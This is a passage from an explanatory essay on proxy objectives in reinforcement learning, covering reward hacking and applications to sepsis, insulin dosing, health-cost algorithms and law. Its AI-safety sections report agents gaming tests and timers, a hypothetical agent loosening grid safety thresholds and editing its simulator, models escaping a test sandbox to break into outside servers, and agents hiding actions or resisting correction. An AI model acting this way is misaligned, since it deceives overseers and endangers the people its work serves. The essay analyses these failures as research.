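where the sum runs over all possible outputs *x*. It is zero if the two policies behave identically, and it grows as the new policy favours outputs that the old one rarely produced. With *d* as the square root of this divergence, the gold reward followed *d*(*α* − *βd*) when the researchers picked the best of several answers, and *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*) under reinforcement learning. The constants *α* and *β* came from fitting the curves to the data. Both curves climb, flatten and then drop, and the first peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β*.

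These curves are now mostly of historical interest. They show disagreement between two reward models rather than between a reward model and people. Gao and colleagues also warned that stronger language models might not follow the same pattern, because the ones they used were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

### Fixed objectives and more capable agents

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, when a proxy is flawed, a better optimiser makes matters much worse beyond a certain point. They consider rewards that depend only on outcomes and that people fix in advance.

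One example of the danger is a hypothetical coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. It is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so that the software still passes. This reduces outages but raises the risk of a huge blackout. An incompetent agent could hardly cause this, since its random changes would never get into the software.

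The theory compares two baselines. The first is the best an agent can do if its policy reflects no knowledge of the world or of what people want. An untrained robot, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the result of skilfully maximising a reward unrelated to what people want. Marklund and colleagues expect the second to be far worse, because a powerful agent would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal. They set a safety threshold, *V*<sub>safe</sub>, between the two baselines and call anything below it a catastrophe.

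They then prove that an agent which perfectly maximises the proxy can reach the threshold only if the proxy contains at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

(1/*p*) × *D*(*V*<sub>safe</sub> ‖ *V*<sub>arb</sub> + *σ*/2)

*V*<sub>arb</sub> is the average true reward from maximising an arbitrary goal, and *σ* is its standard deviation. *D* is the KL divergence between two coin tosses whose chances of heads are these numbers. *p* is the highest probability, across all outcomes, that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome.

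The factor 1/*p* is there because the designers don't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to achieve. If they list only one safe outcome, the agent may be unable to achieve it and will need another. If only one outcome in a million is achievable, the list needs about a million entries.

The total depends heavily on the numbers chosen. With a threshold of 0.5 and 0.001 for the arbitrary goal, *D* is about 4 bits. If *p* is one in a billion, the proxy needs 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is well within reach. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive total because they suppose that identifying a single safe outcome might take terabytes. That could be right if an outcome is a complete record of every prompt, test and log, since nearly all random records would be nonsense. But people don't usually need to describe an acceptable future in such detail.

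The theorem also assumes that the reward for one outcome gives no information about the reward for any other, so learning that one blackout is bad wouldn't help an agent judge the next. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping outcomes that have the same reward. Their conclusion still holds if the outcomes in each group are either all achievable or all unachievable. That condition seems doubtful for the groups people care about. "The lights stay on and nobody has tampered with the sensors" covers a vast number of outcomes, and at least one will nearly always be possible.

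Current AI systems also differ from the theory in that companies usually stop training a model before they release it, so the model is not explicitly maximising any reward when people use it. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this, and leave open whether such a model might behave as if it were. The theorem shows which assumptions someone would have to defend to claim that today's agents are heading for catastrophe, but it doesn't prove that claim. It also shows that a test on a weak agent is poor evidence about a strong one.

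They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. Even with very little information about the true reward, there is some proxy and some moderate degree of optimisation that do better than the harmless baseline. The proof doesn't give a way to find either. A company that can measure the true reward can find the right degree by experiment, but it then has little need for a proxy.

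### Coding agents that exploit their tests

Programming has these problems too, even though a computer can run tests on the code, because tests check only a small part of what programmers want. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a check on the final answer gives careful reasoning and a lucky guess the same reward. An agent that can edit files may also be able to edit the tests. A proof checker such as Lean's, which examines every step, is much harder to exploit in this way.

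According to Longterm Wiki's *Reward Hacking*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found reward hacking in 1 to 2 per cent of attempts at tasks by OpenAI's o3, including cases where the model tampered with the timer that measured its program's speed. The rate was 43 times higher on tasks where o3 could see how the scoring worked, but METR was comparing different sets of tasks, so visibility may not explain the whole difference. Newer models may also have different rates. At a rate of 1 to 2 per cent, a company that gave a model 10,000 tasks a day would have to find 100 to 200 bad results, all of which might have passed their tests.

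A more recent case involved much more capable models. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* reports that two OpenAI models, during a test of their hacking ability, escaped from the isolated test environment and broke into another company's servers to get the solutions. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks. One incident can't establish how often this happens, but it shows how far a capable agent can go to reach a score.

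Companies often add further rewards to encourage good habits, and this can cause reward hacking even when no single reward is faulty. Li and colleagues trained small open models on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for a short one. Asked for the remainder when 46<sup>925</sup> is divided by 21, one model replied only "1", although the answer is 4. In programming, where the extra reward was for speed, some models wrote programs that exited immediately without solving the problem.

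Suppose a model gets one point for a correct answer and one for a short answer. If working through a problem at length gives the correct answer 30 per cent of the time, it earns 0.3 points on average, while a short guess earns the full point for brevity every time. Li and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model of training, any rule that treats the two rewards alike ends up favouring the easier one. In their experiments, reducing the weight on brevity only delayed the collapse into short guesses.

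The proposed remedy is to reward brevity only when the answer is correct. For one model, the chance of getting at least one right answer in four attempts was 22 per cent when the rewards for correctness and brevity were added together, and 58 per cent with the new rule. Under the new rule, its answers were also 44 per cent shorter than those of a model trained for correctness alone. This works well when a computer can check the most important requirement, but in a rubric for advice or letters, that requirement may be the hardest to check.

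### Staying close to a trusted policy

In RLHF, the usual protection is a penalty for moving away from the original language model. Training maximises

*J*<sub>proxy</sub>(*π*) − *β* × *D*(*π*‖*π*<sub>0</sub>)

where *π*<sub>0</sub> is the original model and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. People trust the reward model more on answers like those it has seen, so keeping the new policy close to the old one should keep the reward accurate.

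Kwa and colleagues show that this can fail badly if the reward has heavy-tailed errors. In the hiring example, the error exceeds a million in one case out of a trillion. Suppose a new policy gives answers with errors that large once in 100,000 times and otherwise behaves exactly as before. Its average proxy reward rises by at least 10, although 99,999 out of 100,000 answers are no better than before. The penalty is negligible because the policy's behaviour changes so rarely that the divergence is less than 0.0002.

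This worst case doesn't seem to describe the two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for strange inputs that would score very high. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the language model would almost never have written it. Using it 1 per cent of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a divergence of more than 13. But these were small models, and Kwa and colleagues think future sources of reward may well have heavier tails.

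Another approach is to optimise less. Companies can stop training early, as OpenAI could have done if the boat had raced at first and found the lagoon later. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* suggests limiting how many times more likely any action can be under the new policy than under a trusted one. If the limit is ten, a disaster that the trusted policy causes in one case in a million can happen under the new policy in at most one in 100,000.

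In the hiring example, such caution could mean picking at random from the top tenth instead of hiring the top scorer. This lowers the expected true value from 2.3 to 1.2 with normal errors, but raises it from about 0.1 to about 0.7 with the heavy-tailed errors. The company could choose the better method if it knew which kind of error its test made, but that depends on the largest errors, which are by definition the ones it has rarely or never seen.

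All these methods rely on a policy that people already trust, and they limit how far a system can improve on it. Such a limit would have kept AlphaZero close to the random moves it started with.

### Training against the worst plausible reward

Liu and colleagues try to make better use of an imperfect proxy. They assume only that it has some correlation *r* with the true reward under the reference policy. They consider every reward consistent with this assumption and train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of them.

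Their method comes with a guarantee. If *G* is the gain in proxy reward over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations, the gain in true reward is at least

*r* × *G* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(*χ*² − *G*²)

in the same units. Here *χ*² measures how much the new policy differs from the old in the situations it reaches and the actions it takes there. Suppose *G* is 1 and *χ*² is 2. With a correlation of 0.9, the true reward improves by at least 0.46. With a correlation of 0.4, the guarantee allows it to fall by as much as 0.52.

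Liu and colleagues tested their method in five simulated settings. In one, the agent controls traffic and its proxy rewards speed, while the true objective is shorter journeys. A controller might raise the average speed by holding cars back on a slip road, which would delay the people in them. In another, the agent sets policy in a pandemic, and its proxy omits the political cost. The new method had better worst-case results than an earlier method that penalises distance from the reference policy, and it remained competitive on the true reward.

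The guarantee covers only situations that the reference policy sometimes reaches. Liu and colleagues also say there is no principled way to choose *r*. The values that worked best ranged from 0.3 to 0.9. They also tried a version that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, which was easier to interpret but did worse when the true reward depended on features missing from training. The method therefore protects well against giving known considerations the wrong weight, but much less well against leaving one out.

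### Learning the reward from people

After the boat race, OpenAI suggested that a program could learn from human demonstrations, since nearly all people would try to finish the course. It also thought a very small amount of human feedback might have kept the boat out of the lagoon. Both ideas seem right for *CoastRunners*, where anyone can tell good driving from bad.

Where quality is harder to judge, a reward model may learn to reward a feature that often accompanies quality instead of quality itself. In an example from Gao and colleagues, people prefer answers that are long because they are informative. The reward model may then learn to reward length, and training produces longer answers that are no better. Combining the scores of several reward models is a common safeguard, but in Liu and colleagues' experiments it brought only a limited improvement in the true reward.

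Marklund and colleagues suggest that people should keep correcting the reward as the agent works, instead of setting it permanently at the start. The agent could also ask about outcomes it is unsure of. In Silver and Sutton's "Welcome to the Era of Experience", the network that combines signals into a reward relies on similar corrections from users.

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of reinforcement learning agents, objects that such corrections would fail once an agent became capable enough. If the agent earned reward for the user's fitness, its most effective plan might be to force the user to exercise. Adding a penalty for signs of distress would give it a reason to suppress those signs. Choosing among combinations of signals wouldn't help if every combination rewarded something dangerous when pursued to the limit. Byrnes accepts that programmers can usually watch an agent, find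 the flaw and change the reward, as they could with the boat. But an agent that could plan well in the real world would foresee this interference and might hide what it was doing.

In a podcast, Silver offered a partial answer to such worries. He considered the thought experiment of a machine that covers the world in paperclips because someone told it to make as many as possible. If the machine's overall goal were human well-being, he said, it would notice that the paperclips were causing distress and change course. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers and that the problem needed much more research. His answer works if the feedback arrives before the harm is irreversible and the agent can't control the feedback. Byrnes objects that the proposal ensures neither condition.

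Others reply that companies will have to solve reward hacking anyway, because an agent that cheats is of little use. Commercial pressure should remove the failures that customers notice, and Byrnes himself expected companies to correct the dishonesty of models like o3 without any new ideas. But a hospital or a power company could use an agent for years without noticing that it had loosened a safety threshold.

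Another reply is that learners don't always do whatever would earn them the most reward. People learn partly from pleasure and pain, yet many refuse to try an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicts. An agent might likewise come to care about a person's fitness and leave the heart-rate monitor alone. Byrnes agrees that this can happen, but regards it as a further source of uncertainty. Someone who avoids a drug is protecting their present aims from change, and an agent that protected its own aims might resist its programmers' corrections.

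Byrnes's argument is mainly about future agents that learn nearly everything from experience. He worries less about today's language models, because most of their behaviour comes from imitating human writing, and he thinks a safe reward for the more powerful agents probably exists. One existing option is to reward an agent only for results over a short period, such as the next hour, so that it has less to gain from an elaborate plan to control its users. However, this gives up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton consider one of the main attractions of learning from experience.

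## Healthcare: treatment modelled as a game with a reward

Doctors, too, often have to choose between an early result and a later one that matters more. A drug can raise a patient's blood pressure within minutes, but whether the patient is alive three months later depends on many further decisions. Reinforcement learning seems to suit this problem because it values a decision by everything that follows from it. Researchers have often tested it on sepsis, a condition in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis is a leading cause of death in hospitals, and doctors disagree about how best to treat it.

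### Sepsis as a game

Doctors treat sepsis by fighting the infection and by giving patients fluid through a drip and *vasopressors*, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Fluid and vasopressors can both do harm, and the right amounts are uncertain. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes a program, the AI Clinician, built to choose these amounts. It learned from the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. The researchers then tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals.

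The researchers divided each patient's record into four-hour steps, covering up to 72 hours, and described each step by 48 variables such as age, heart rate and blood test results. A computer grouped similar descriptions into 750 states. For the actions, the researchers divided fluid doses into five levels, starting with none, and did the same for vasopressors, which gave 25 combinations. The reward was 100 points if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with no other rewards. The second database had no 90-day results, so its reward depended on whether the patient survived the hospital stay.

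The program also needed the rules of the game, which here meant how each combination of doses changes a patient's state. Nobody knows these exactly, so the researchers estimated them from patient records. For each state and combination of doses, they counted how often patients moved to each of the other states, and used these frequencies as probabilities. They ignored any transition that occurred fewer than five times, so that the program would choose only among treatments doctors had used. A computer could then use this simplified model to find the doses with the highest expected reward for every state.

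Komorowski and colleagues estimated the average reward on the second database at 56.9 for the doctors' treatment and 84.5 for the AI Clinician's. The program recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave, and would have put patients on vasopressors 30 per cent of the time instead of 17. Death rates were lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give roughly the recommended doses. But the program had not treated anyone, and all these figures came from records of doctors' treatment.

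### What the records leave out

Two patients with similar test results belong to the same state even if a nurse can see that one has cold, mottled skin and is getting worse. Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to supply some of the missing information with a mathematical model of the heart and blood vessels, which estimates quantities that the usual monitors don't show.

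The training data used by Nanayakkara and colleagues also left out some families' decisions, made after talking to the doctors, to stop treatment. As patients came close to death, the program consistently recommended vasopressors, while doctors gave them only about 40 per cent of the time, and much less often in the last ten hours. Because the missing decisions could explain this difference, the researchers warn against concluding that the doctors were wrong.

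Komorowski and colleagues tried to exclude such patients by removing anyone whose vasopressors had stopped and who died within a day. If some remain, a program may learn to imitate the withdrawal of treatment as though it saved people. A paper in *Code Red on the Range* (2026), an AMIA conference session on sepsis, calls this "toxic mimicry" and argues that standard evaluation methods can't detect it.

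Doctors treat the sickest patients most aggressively, and these patients also die most often, so in the records aggressive treatment is associated with death even where it helps. Statisticians call this general problem *confounding*. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) found in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* that confounding biased learned policies against aggressive treatment. Researchers can adjust for how ill patients were, but only as far as the records show it.

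A program that learns from a fixed set of records can't correct its mistakes by trial and error the way AlphaZero did. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021) explain in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that such programs tend to overrate actions missing from their data, even when the records come from excellent doctors.

The records may also contain too little information about the treatments doctors do use. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, trained models on data from 33,779 patients to predict how the severity of their illness would change over the next 6 to 18 hours. The predictions were about as accurate when the models weren't given the doses. The differences between doctors' doses may have been too small to matter much, or the models may not have used the information well; Park and colleagues consider both explanations. If the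 first is right, no learning method could find the best dose in those records, however many patients they covered.

### A reward that comes too late

The AI Clinician received one reward per patient, at the end of the record. AlphaZero also received one result per game, but it learned from millions of games. The AI Clinician had only thousands of patients, which makes it much harder to work out which of a dozen or more doses affected the outcome.

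Many researchers therefore add earlier rewards, often based on the SOFA score, which rates organ failure from 0 to 24. Riachi and colleagues describe one program that lost points when a patient's score was high or rising. It learned to recommend less aggressive treatment for the patients with the most severe sepsis. Its designers attributed this to a shortage of severe cases, but Omer Gottesman and colleagues offered a more worrying explanation. In the records, severely ill patients received strong treatment and still had high SOFA scores, so the program learned from examples in which penalties followed strong treatment. The records included no severely ill patients who went without treatment, so the program could not learn that leaving them untreated was worse.

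Those extra rewards were not potential-based, so they could change which policy was best. Researchers also disagree about which rewards to use. *Position* (2024), a critical review of the field, notes that some sepsis studies reward only survival after 90 days, while others add clinical risk scores and weight them differently. Two programs can therefore recommend different doses for the same patient, each optimal under its own reward.

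Komorowski and colleagues had a good medical reason to reward only survival. As they note in a later article, treatments that improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels in the short term have sometimes made long-term survival worse, and experienced doctors often warn junior colleagues against "making the numbers look good". Rewarding only survival makes learning harder because the reward comes late, but it is closer to what patients want.

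### Estimating a policy that nobody has tried

Testing a new policy on patients could kill them if it is bad, so researchers first use off-policy evaluation to estimate its results from existing records. In a common method, *importance sampling*, each patient's record gets a weight. For a single decision, the weight is

*w* = (chance that the new policy would choose this treatment) / (chance that doctors would choose it)

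If a patient's record contains several decisions, the weights for all of them are multiplied together. Komorowski and colleagues used *weighted* importance sampling, which estimates the value of the new policy as

Σ *wG* / Σ *w*

where *G* is a patient's total reward and the sums run over all patients. Records that resemble what the new policy would have done count for more.

Suppose the records contain 100 patients in the same state. Doctors gave a drug to 80 of them, of whom 48 survived, and withheld it from 20, of whom 18 survived. With 100 points for each survivor and −100 for each death, the doctors' policy scores 32 on average. To score a policy of never giving the drug, the evaluation gives the 80 treated patients a weight of 0, because the new policy would not have treated them, and the other 20 a weight of 1/0.2, or 5, each. The new policy's estimated score is therefore the average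 reward of those 20 patients, which is 80. Withholding the drug seems far better than what the doctors did.

This would be a fair estimate if the doctors had chosen whom to treat at random. But suppose they withheld the drug from patients who looked less ill, based on signs that the record doesn't show, and that only eight of the 80 treated patients would have survived without it. Under the new policy, 26 of the 100 would then survive, and its true score would be −48. Collecting more records of the same kind would not correct the error.

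Importance sampling also becomes less reliable as treatments get longer. Suppose a new policy recommends one dose at each step, and doctors choose that dose half the time. Over ten steps, only about one patient in a thousand will have received the recommended dose every time. To keep the other records from getting a weight of zero, Komorowski and colleagues assumed that their policy would choose the recommended dose 99 per cent of the time and another dose otherwise. Even so, in a thousand records, the single patient who matched at every step would typically carry about 90 per cent of the total weight, so the estimate would depend mostly on whether that patient lived.

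The AI Clinician's score suggests that something like this happened. Each step of delay reduced a reward's value by 1 per cent, so survival was worth only about 84 points at the start of a full 72-hour record, and slightly more in a shorter one. The average score of 84.5 therefore implies that nearly every patient would have survived. About 16 per cent of the patients in that database died in hospital, and it is hard to believe that better doses of fluid and vasopressors would have saved almost all of them. More likely, the records with the most weight mostly belonged to survivors.

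### The critics and the reply

In 2019 Russell Jeter and colleagues questioned whether the AI Clinician learns optimal treatment. They pointed out that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors' policy. According to Park and colleagues, they also argued that the program might recommend dangerous treatments for the sickest patients. Many of these patients die, so common treatments have low average rewards, while a rare treatment can look excellent after a few lucky results.

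The program's creators replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They agreed that the score for giving no drugs was misleading, since it counted only the healthiest patients, but denied that the same bias explained their own result. They argued that this bias would have led the AI Clinician to recommend no treatment most of the time, whereas it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave.

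The AI Clinician's creators also objected to the critics' attempt to reproduce their work. Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom received both fluids and vasopressors, so their data were of little use for judging when to start either. The creators thought the critics had cherry-picked one patient to discuss in detail. They added that the AI Clinician was a proof of concept, nowhere near ready to guide treatment, and that they had always said it needed testing on real patients.

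The creators are right that their program doesn't simply withhold drugs and that the reproduction is weak. But their reply doesn't make the estimated benefit reliable. An evaluation method that overrates one policy because of which patients it counts may also overrate others, including policies that recommend plenty of treatment.

As further evidence, they reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5 per cent of patients had received the recommended doses. In the other 237, almost a third, the recommendation rested on 5 per cent of patients or fewer. They also used the model to simulate the doctors' own policy, and it predicted a death rate of 22.47 per cent, against an actual rate of 22.5. This shows that the model could reproduce the death rate under the treatment it had learned from, but not that it could predict the results of different treatment.

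### Data with the times out of step

Tang, Yao and colleagues reported in *Off by a beat* (npj Digital Medicine, 2026) that a common way of preparing sepsis data also misaligns the timing of events. This can happen with the method used for the AI Clinician, whose developers averaged measurements such as blood pressure over four-hour steps and recorded the highest vasopressor dose given in the same four hours. The state could therefore include measurements taken after the treatment had begun.

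Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 50 from noon until one o'clock, when a doctor starts a vasopressor, and 70 from then until four. The average for the four-hour step is 65, which is the usual target in sepsis. Because this average combines the low reading that prompted the treatment with the improvement that followed, the data appear to show a doctor giving the drug to someone whose pressure was already acceptable. A program trained on such data learns to respond to averages that partly reflect the treatment it is supposed to choose. A doctor who consults it at one o'clock can't supply the average it needs, because that depends on readings from the next three hours.

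Fixed time steps can cause problems even without this mistake, because doctors don't make decisions on a schedule. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) tested this in a simple grid world and a diabetes simulator. It found that policies trained on regular steps performed badly when the time between decisions varied. Evaluations that used records cut into the same steps couldn't reveal this weakness, so someone relying on them might wrongly start a trial on patients.

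One possible remedy is to use shorter time steps. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2026) compared several lengths and got the best overall results with steps of one or two hours. But shorter steps also mean more decisions per patient, and importance sampling multiplies one weight for each decision. A 72-hour record has 72 weights with one-hour steps, compared with 18 with four-hour steps, so the estimate may depend on even fewer patients.

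### When to start vasopressin

More recent research addresses a narrower question, the timing of a second drug in septic shock, when a sepsis patient's blood pressure stays dangerously low. Doctors first give the vasopressor norepinephrine and may then add another, vasopressin, but nobody knows the best time to start it. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to look for a rule. The study, known as OVISS, covered 14,453 patients at 232 US hospitals.

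The program learned from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals. Every hour, for up to 120 hours, it chose whether to start vasopressin. Its reward combined survival in hospital with changes in blood pressure, SOFA score, norepinephrine dose and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when organs are short of oxygen. The researchers then tested the resulting rule on 10,217 patients in three other databases.

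The rule would have started vasopressin in 87 per cent of those patients, whereas doctors gave it to 31 per cent. It would also have started the drug earlier and at lower doses of norepinephrine. When doctors' decisions agreed with the rule, the odds of dying in hospital were 19 per cent lower, after adjustment for recorded differences between patients. Simpler rules, such as starting vasopressin when lactate passes a certain level, did worse than the doctors.

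The study used data from many hospitals and adjusted for changes in patients' condition over time, and its tests for false associations found none. But doctors still chose who got vasopressin. The data didn't include the source of the infection or when doctors brought it under control, and either could affect both their decisions and the patient's survival. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated that a hidden factor could explain the whole association if it raised both the likelihood of following the rule and the likelihood of death by a little over 45 per cent. A factor that strong is quite plausible in intensive care.

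The result also depended on how the researchers set up the game, and was no longer statistically significant when they used two-hour steps or weighted every part of the reward equally. Vasopressin lets doctors use less norepinephrine, so if the reward favours lower norepinephrine doses, the program can gain points by starting vasopressin even when the patient is no more likely to live. The association with survival is separate evidence, but it can't show that giving the drug to nearly three times as many people would help. Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomised trials before anyone uses the rule to treat patients.

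### Insulin doses and the advantage of quick feedback

Diabetes suits the game model better. In type 2 diabetes the body doesn't use insulin properly, and many patients eventually need insulin injections to control their blood glucose. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages the body over years, while too much can make glucose dangerously low within hours.

*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 149 patients at three hospitals in China. An AI system recommended daily insulin doses for 75 of the patients, and doctors checked each recommendation before use. Senior specialists chose the doses for the other 74. Sensors recorded every patient's glucose for five days, and the main result was the share of time that glucose was between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre.

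Patients in the AI group spent 76.4 per cent of the time in that range, compared with 73.6 per cent for the specialists' patients. The trial was too small to show that the AI system was better, since the plausible differences ran from 2.7 percentage points worse to 8 points better. But the result met the standard the researchers had set in advance for calling the system "non-inferior", which was to rule out a result more than 6 points worse. Neither group had any severe low glucose. Doctors accepted 752 of the system's 760 recommendations, so the trial tested something close to the system's own policy.

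Several features of glucose control make it easier to model as a game. A cheap test measures the main quantity of interest, the action is a dose of one drug, and its effect appears within hours. A doctor who chooses a slightly wrong dose today can adjust it for the same patient tomorrow. Specialists also largely agree on the target range. The researchers made the task more regular by providing standard meals and excluding people with severe infections, serious heart or kidney disease, or an operation during their stay.

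The trial shows that software can match specialists at a narrow medical task with quick, measurable results. It doesn't show that a reward-maximising policy works, because Ying, Fan and colleagues describe their system as machine learning based on health records, not as reinforcement learning. The target range is also still a proxy. Patients want to avoid blindness, kidney failure and early death, and five days is too short to observe those outcomes.

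Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, used reinforcement learning to choose insulin doses, but tested it only on records and with expert reviewers. Two endocrinologists, who could see how each patient's glucose later developed, chose ideal doses for 20 patients. At the hospital that had supplied the training data, the program's hourly doses differed from theirs by 0.9 units on average, against 1.97 for the doctors who had treated the patients. At other hospitals the program's advantage was smaller, with average differences of 1.90 units against 2.24. These results are encouraging, but no patient received the program's doses.

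### How far each study gets

Randomised trials of AI in intensive care remain rare. Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, searched for trials up to November 2025 and found ten, five of AI and five of other computerised advice, with about 100,000 patients in total. Eight reported an improvement in at least one measure of how care was delivered, such as spotting a decline earlier or following a protocol more closely. Only two reported fewer deaths. One tested a model that predicts sepsis and the other an early-warning system, so both warned staff and left the choice of treatment to them.

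*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) compares such different kinds of evidence using a ladder with six rungs. A study needs the lower rungs as well as the higher ones. The table applies the ladder to three of the studies.

| Rung and its question | AI Clinician | OVISS | Insulin trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Formulation*: does the model fit the medical decision? | Partly: survival is a good aim, but four-hour steps are coarse | Partly: one clear decision, but a debatable mix of rewards | Largely: a narrow task with an accepted target |
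| *Identification*: can the data support the comparison? | Doubtful: doctors' reasons are missing | Uncertain: adjusted, but important facts are missing | Yes: patients were assigned at random |
| *Estimation*: does the policy seem to improve results? | Yes, but the estimate is implausibly high | Yes, in the three outside databases | About as good as specialists |
| *Stress testing*: does the result survive reasonable changes? | Partly: tested at other hospitals, but with the same evaluation method | Partly: not with two-hour steps or equal reward weights | Partly: similar results with different types of insulin treatment |
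| *Prospective study*: does it help when people use it? | Not tested | Not tested | Yes, for five days |
| *Lifecycle*: does the benefit last after deployment? | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

Zhao thinks work on old records is useful because it can identify promising treatments and rule out policies that the data don't support, before anyone puts a patient at risk. But Zhao considers it a mistake to describe a high estimated reward as an improvement in care. On this view, OVISS is a good reason to run a trial of earlier vasopressin, but not to start giving it earlier. Zhao also argues that when small changes to a reward produce very different policies, the researchers have found a problem with the reward rather than a winning policy.

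Prospective testing matters partly because doctors don't simply carry out a program's recommendations. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, showed 24 intensive-care clinicians the AI Clinician's advice on real cases. Some ignored it, some relied on it, and some accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole. Others negotiated, for instance by following one part of the advice and delaying another. The patient would then receive a mixture of treatments that neither the program nor the doctor would have chosen alone, so no estimate of the program's own policy would apply.

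Zhao's first rung also covers the choice of rewards and limits. Zhao advises against relying on a large penalty to enforce an absolute rule, such as never giving a drug to someone with a known allergy, because a program may still break the rule if it expects a larger reward elsewhere. It is safer to remove the forbidden action from the list of available actions. This is easy for a known allergy, but much harder for a goal such as treating people according to their needs.

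### When cost stands for need

A badly formulated objective can affect far more people than any sepsis program has. Many US health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments, to patients with complex needs. To choose these patients, many used commercial software that predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year. This was reasonable, since sick people usually need more care and care costs money. The software didn't use reinforcement learning, but cost was still a proxy objective for health need.

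In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) compared the scores from one widely used product with the medical records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at a large teaching hospital. Patients in the top 3 per cent of scores were automatically considered for the extra help. At that threshold, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, with an average of 4.8 chronic conditions compared with 3.8.

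The software didn't use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so checking only the accuracy of those predictions would not have revealed the bias. The bias came from treating low predicted costs as a sign that someone needed little help. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white ones. Poverty, difficulty getting to appointments and distrust of doctors all reduce the care people receive, and therefore how much is spent on them.

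Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that if the sickest patients qualified regardless of race, the Black share of those who automatically qualified would rise from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. They then worked with the manufacturer on a new version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which by their measure reduced the bias by 84 per cent. The data and the learning method could stay largely the same, because the main fault was the choice of what to predict.

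Zhao also warns that if such a system runs for years and a group receives fewer resources, the records may show less benefit from treating that group, which can seem to justify giving it even less. Measuring illness directly weakens this cycle but doesn't remove it, because a condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. Someone who rarely sees a doctor has both low costs and few diagnoses, so even the corrected score can underestimate how much help they need.

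## Criminal justice: decisions without an agreed score

A criminal trial resembles a game more closely than hospital care does. It has two sides, a judge who enforces the rules, and a verdict that decides which side wins. Legal philosophers have often compared law to games. *What's in a Game?* (Kwak, 2017) recounts how the British philosopher H. L. A. Hart surprised his Harvard students in 1957 by comparing law to baseball, and discusses Andrei Marmor's later article "How Law Is Like Chess". If the resemblance is close enough, courts might be a good place to use methods that learned to win at Go.

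### What trials and games share

Games and trials are most alike in how their rules work. In *Two Concepts of Rules*, the philosopher Rawls (1955) used *practice* to mean any activity whose rules define its roles, moves and penalties, and gave games and trials as examples. Anyone can run or swing a bat, but a player can steal a base only in a game of baseball, because the rules create that move. Legal rules create conviction in the same way, so only a court can convict a person, even though anyone can lock a person in a room.

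People who take part in a practice can't decide case by case whether its rules are worth following. Rawls imagines a batter who asks for a fourth strike because it would be best on the whole this time. The other players would take this as a joke. They might agree that baseball would be better with four strikes, but then they would be discussing how to change the game. Rawls thought punishment worked similarly. Legislators ask whether a law will benefit society in the future, while a judge asks whether this person has broken it.

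Rawls invented an institution called "telishment" to show what happens without this division. Its officials may stage a trial and condemn an innocent man during a wave of crimes like the one he is charged with, if they think the example would do good. This might prevent some crimes, but nobody would know whether a convicted man was guilty, people would fear being next, and little would stop the officials from telishing anyone they liked. Rawls concluded that even someone who judges institutions purely by results would be very unlikely to approve of this one.

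A program that chose sentences to minimise future crime would decide individual cases, which is a judge's job, by a standard that belongs to legislators. It would punish an innocent person whenever it estimated that doing so would lead to less crime. Its designers could rule out that action only if the program could already identify who was innocent, which is what a trial has to find out.

Criminal justice also differs from games because defendants, unlike chess players, don't choose to take part and can't leave if they dislike the rules. Many rules of procedure protect people in this position, such as the right to a lawyer and the requirement that the prosecution prove its case. These rules have a reason outside the activity itself, as Suits said moral rules do, even though they make convictions harder to obtain, a little as obstacles make golf harder.

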